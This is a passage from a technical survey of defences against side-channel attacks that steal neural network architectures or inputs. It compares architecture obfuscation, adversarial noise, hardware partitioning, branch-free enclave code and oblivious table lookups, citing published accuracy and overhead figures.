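A disguised network may be very different from the original and still be worth stealing. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The disguise that differed most from it in architecture scored 93.02% after training, so an attacker who copied the disguise would have a better network than the victim's.

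Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker recovers the disguised design perfectly and can train it as well as its owner could. Their tool, ObfuNAS, looks for disguised designs that train badly. One method adds a shortcut and multiplies its output by zero, so the owner's network works exactly as before. The attacker can see the shortcut in the trace but not the zero multiplier, so a copy trained from scratch has a working shortcut that interferes with training.

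The table compares the accuracy of several networks with that of copies trained from their obfuscated architectures. Zhou and colleagues left out two of NeurObfuscator's methods because those methods make low-level changes and ObfuNAS does not.

| Victim | Original | Copy of ObfuNAS disguise | Copy of NeurObfuscator disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, network 1 | 84.61% | 82.65% | 87.11% |
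| NAS-Bench-101, network 2 | 89.63% | 87.02% | 91.73% |
| NAS-Bench-101, network 3 | 93.67% | 92.94% | 93.53% |
| AlphaNet, smallest | 77.78% | 77.41% | 77.96% |
| AlphaNet, largest | 80.82% | 80.85% | 81.23% |

NeurObfuscator's disguises often made the copy better, probably because they made the network bigger. The disguised version of network 1 needed more than five times as much arithmetic as the original.

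ObfuNAS reduced the copy's accuracy most on network 2, by 2.6 percentage points, while adding 14% more arithmetic. It had almost no effect on the eight AlphaNet networks, and three of the copies were slightly better than the originals. Zhou and colleagues say that losing even one percentage point makes theft meaningless. That seems too strong, since the thief still gets a nearly equivalent network without having to run the search that found it. A thief who suspects some of the shortcuts can also train versions without them.

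The better measure depends on the attacker's goal. A competitor cares about accuracy, but someone preparing images that the victim network will misclassify may need a similar network. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the second goal with VGG-11. The victim network misclassified 98% of images prepared on a copy of the unprotected network. With the DNN-Alias disguise, the success rate was 0.2%, and NeuroUnlock raised it to 51%. But images prepared on ResNet-34, a published network, succeeded 88% of the time, so an attacker could have ignored the trace.

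### Noise aimed at the attacker's classifier

Many recent attacks use neural networks trained to ignore random noise. Ahmadi and colleagues report that 30% noise did not reduce the success rate of DeepSniffer, an attack on GPUs.

*AdvProtego* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds false events designed to exploit the weaknesses of such an attack, much as small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. The defender trains a stand-in for the attacker's neural network and calculates which extra events would make it err most. A separate module then produces those events at the right moments during inference.

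Unlike the three rewriting tools, AdvProtego has results for a CPU cache attack. Yan and colleagues used it to defend PyTorch and OpenBLAS on an AMD server processor against the Flush+Reload attack in *NASPY*. The module made extra calls to the packing routines that the attack monitors. The attack's layer error rate was 1.37, compared with 0.52 and 0.62 under two earlier noise defences, and inference was not measurably slower.

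The defender can also steer the attacker towards a poor design. For ImageNet, AdvProtego searched for a network that would train badly and found one with accuracy 13.6 points below the victim's. The networks the cache attack recovered were on average 9.9 points less accurate than the victim.

The tests against attackers who knew about the defence used a GPU and a programmable chip (FPGA), not a CPU cache. On the GPU, the best of three filters reduced the error rate from 1.57 to 0.89. That removes more than 40% of the errors, though Yan and colleagues call the improvement marginal. None of these attackers trained their neural networks on traces recorded with the defence running, although such training could teach the networks to recognise the false events.

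In the CPU version, the module can only add calls, so every real call still appears in an exact trace. The false calls are designed to exploit the mistakes of a particular kind of classifier, and they don't guarantee protection against someone who analyses the trace differently. A malicious host that tracks each program's pages could ignore calls from a separate decoy or noise program.

### Removing shared hardware and memory

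If the attacker and victim share nothing that carries a signal, repeating the measurement doesn't help. But each kind of separation blocks only certain observations:

| Change | What it stops | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared memory pages | Flush+Reload | Prime+Probe | Each program needs its own copy of the library |
| Partitioning the last-level cache | Prime+Probe between partitions of that cache | Attacks on caches within a shared core | 0.7% longer running time for CATalyst, one such system |
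| Running one program at a time on each core | Watching the L1 cache while the victim runs | Attacks on the last-level cache | 25% to 35% of performance in some cases |
| A dedicated machine | Attacks by other customers' programs | Attacks by the machine's operator; timing of responses by users | The customer pays for any unused capacity |

The CATalyst figure comes from Yan and colleagues' comparison for AdvProtego. It may be too low for a large network that needs more cache than its partition provides.

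Hardware makers also have to find every shared component, and NVIDIA's GPU partitions missed the memory barriers on the H100.

Customers usually can't make these changes themselves. In 2018, Hong and colleagues noted that defences requiring special hardware or kernel changes had remained optional or rare because of their effect on performance. In 2020, Hong and colleagues added that cloud providers would have to change their whole infrastructure. Both papers therefore concentrate on changes to the machine-learning framework. Separation also doesn't protect against a malicious host, because the host controls the partitions.

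### Code that runs the same way for every input

Privado, the defence that Grover and colleagues built for SGX enclaves, removes the differences in memory access that their attack exploits. These differences arise where Torch writes a value only if a comparison has a certain result.

Privado replaces this choice with a conditional move, a processor instruction that copies a value between two registers only if a condition holds. The program loads both numbers, compares them, performs the conditional move and writes the result. Registers are inside the processor core, so the host can't see whether the copy took place. It sees the same reads and write either way. A ReLU, for example, now writes a number to every position, even where the number was already positive. A compiler tool makes these changes throughout Torch automatically.

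To test the result, Grover and colleagues recorded every instruction and memory address while 11 image networks ran on their test images. They found that each network's traces did not differ between images. An attacker who had these complete, error-free traces would learn nothing about which image the network had processed, even from repeated inferences on the same image.

The test was exacting, but it isn't a proof for inputs that Grover and colleagues didn't try. They acknowledge that their tool, Privado, could miss a branch written in assembly language. Privado rewrites Torch, so it would probably leave a separate mathematical library unchanged, including the exponential routine from which Spielman and colleagues later recovered weights. It also doesn't hide the architecture or protect against timing attacks.

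The branch-free code made inference about 1% slower on average. For ResNet50, the time inside the enclave rose from 6.19 to 6.21 seconds. Compared with running outside an enclave, the whole system was 17.18% slower on average, but ranged from 27.4% faster for LeNet to 90.4% slower for AlexNet. Most of the slowdown came from SGX's memory limit of about 90 MB, which forced larger networks to swap pages in and out. Some small networks ran faster inside the enclave because SGX's library allocated memory more efficiently.

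### Leaving the fix to software developers

According to Spielman and colleagues, Intel makes developers responsible for avoiding secret-dependent memory accesses in SGX enclaves. Intel took a similar position on TDXRay in 2026.

Since a compiler can add or remove branches, Spielman and colleagues examined the compiled activation functions in several frameworks. In the table, "safe" means that they found no memory accesses that depended on the input:

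| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, default settings | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | – | Unsafe | Safe with vector instructions |

Most of the safe results are a side effect of optimising for speed, so an update could undo them without anyone noticing. Spielman and colleagues recommend that developers check machine-learning libraries for such leaks as strictly as they check cryptographic ones. The repairs can be small. Two extra lines fixed the max-pooling leak in PyTorch.

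### Table lookups and skipped work

Conditional moves add little overhead because both possible results are already available. Hiding which table row a language model looks up is harder. The simplest method is to read every row and keep only the required one.

For an embedding table with 32,768 rows of 8,192 bytes, this means reading 268 MB for each token. A computer that reads 50 GB per second would need about 5.4 milliseconds. If the model normally generates 100 tokens per second, each token would take 15.4 milliseconds instead of 10.

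A detokeniser's table is much smaller. It has 128,000 entries of 32 bytes each, or about 4 MB, so a full scan takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the same speed. The program would also have to hide where it reads the token's text, for example by storing every piece of text in an entry of the same length. With both changes, an attacker with an exact trace could tell that the model had produced a token but not which one.

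Oblivious RAM, which encrypts data and keeps moving it around in memory, hides which row a lookup uses without having to read the whole table. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a roughly tenfold slowdown for programs that use it. Protecting only the lookups should cause a smaller slowdown, since lookups are a small part of a language model's work.

Moving the embedding lookup to a GPU takes it out of the CPU's cache and may add no overhead if the table fits in the GPU's memory. Hugging Face's Transformers library already did this when Gao and colleagues tested it. The detokeniser would still need separate protection.

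If a program saves time by skipping part of the network, the most direct defence is to compute all of it. In the sparsest model that Jo and colleagues attacked, the program would then have to read the weights of about 68 times as many neurons in the step they monitored. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, running all 64 experts in a layer instead of six would require more than ten times as much expert computation. With that much extra computation, a developer might do better to use an ordinary dense model.
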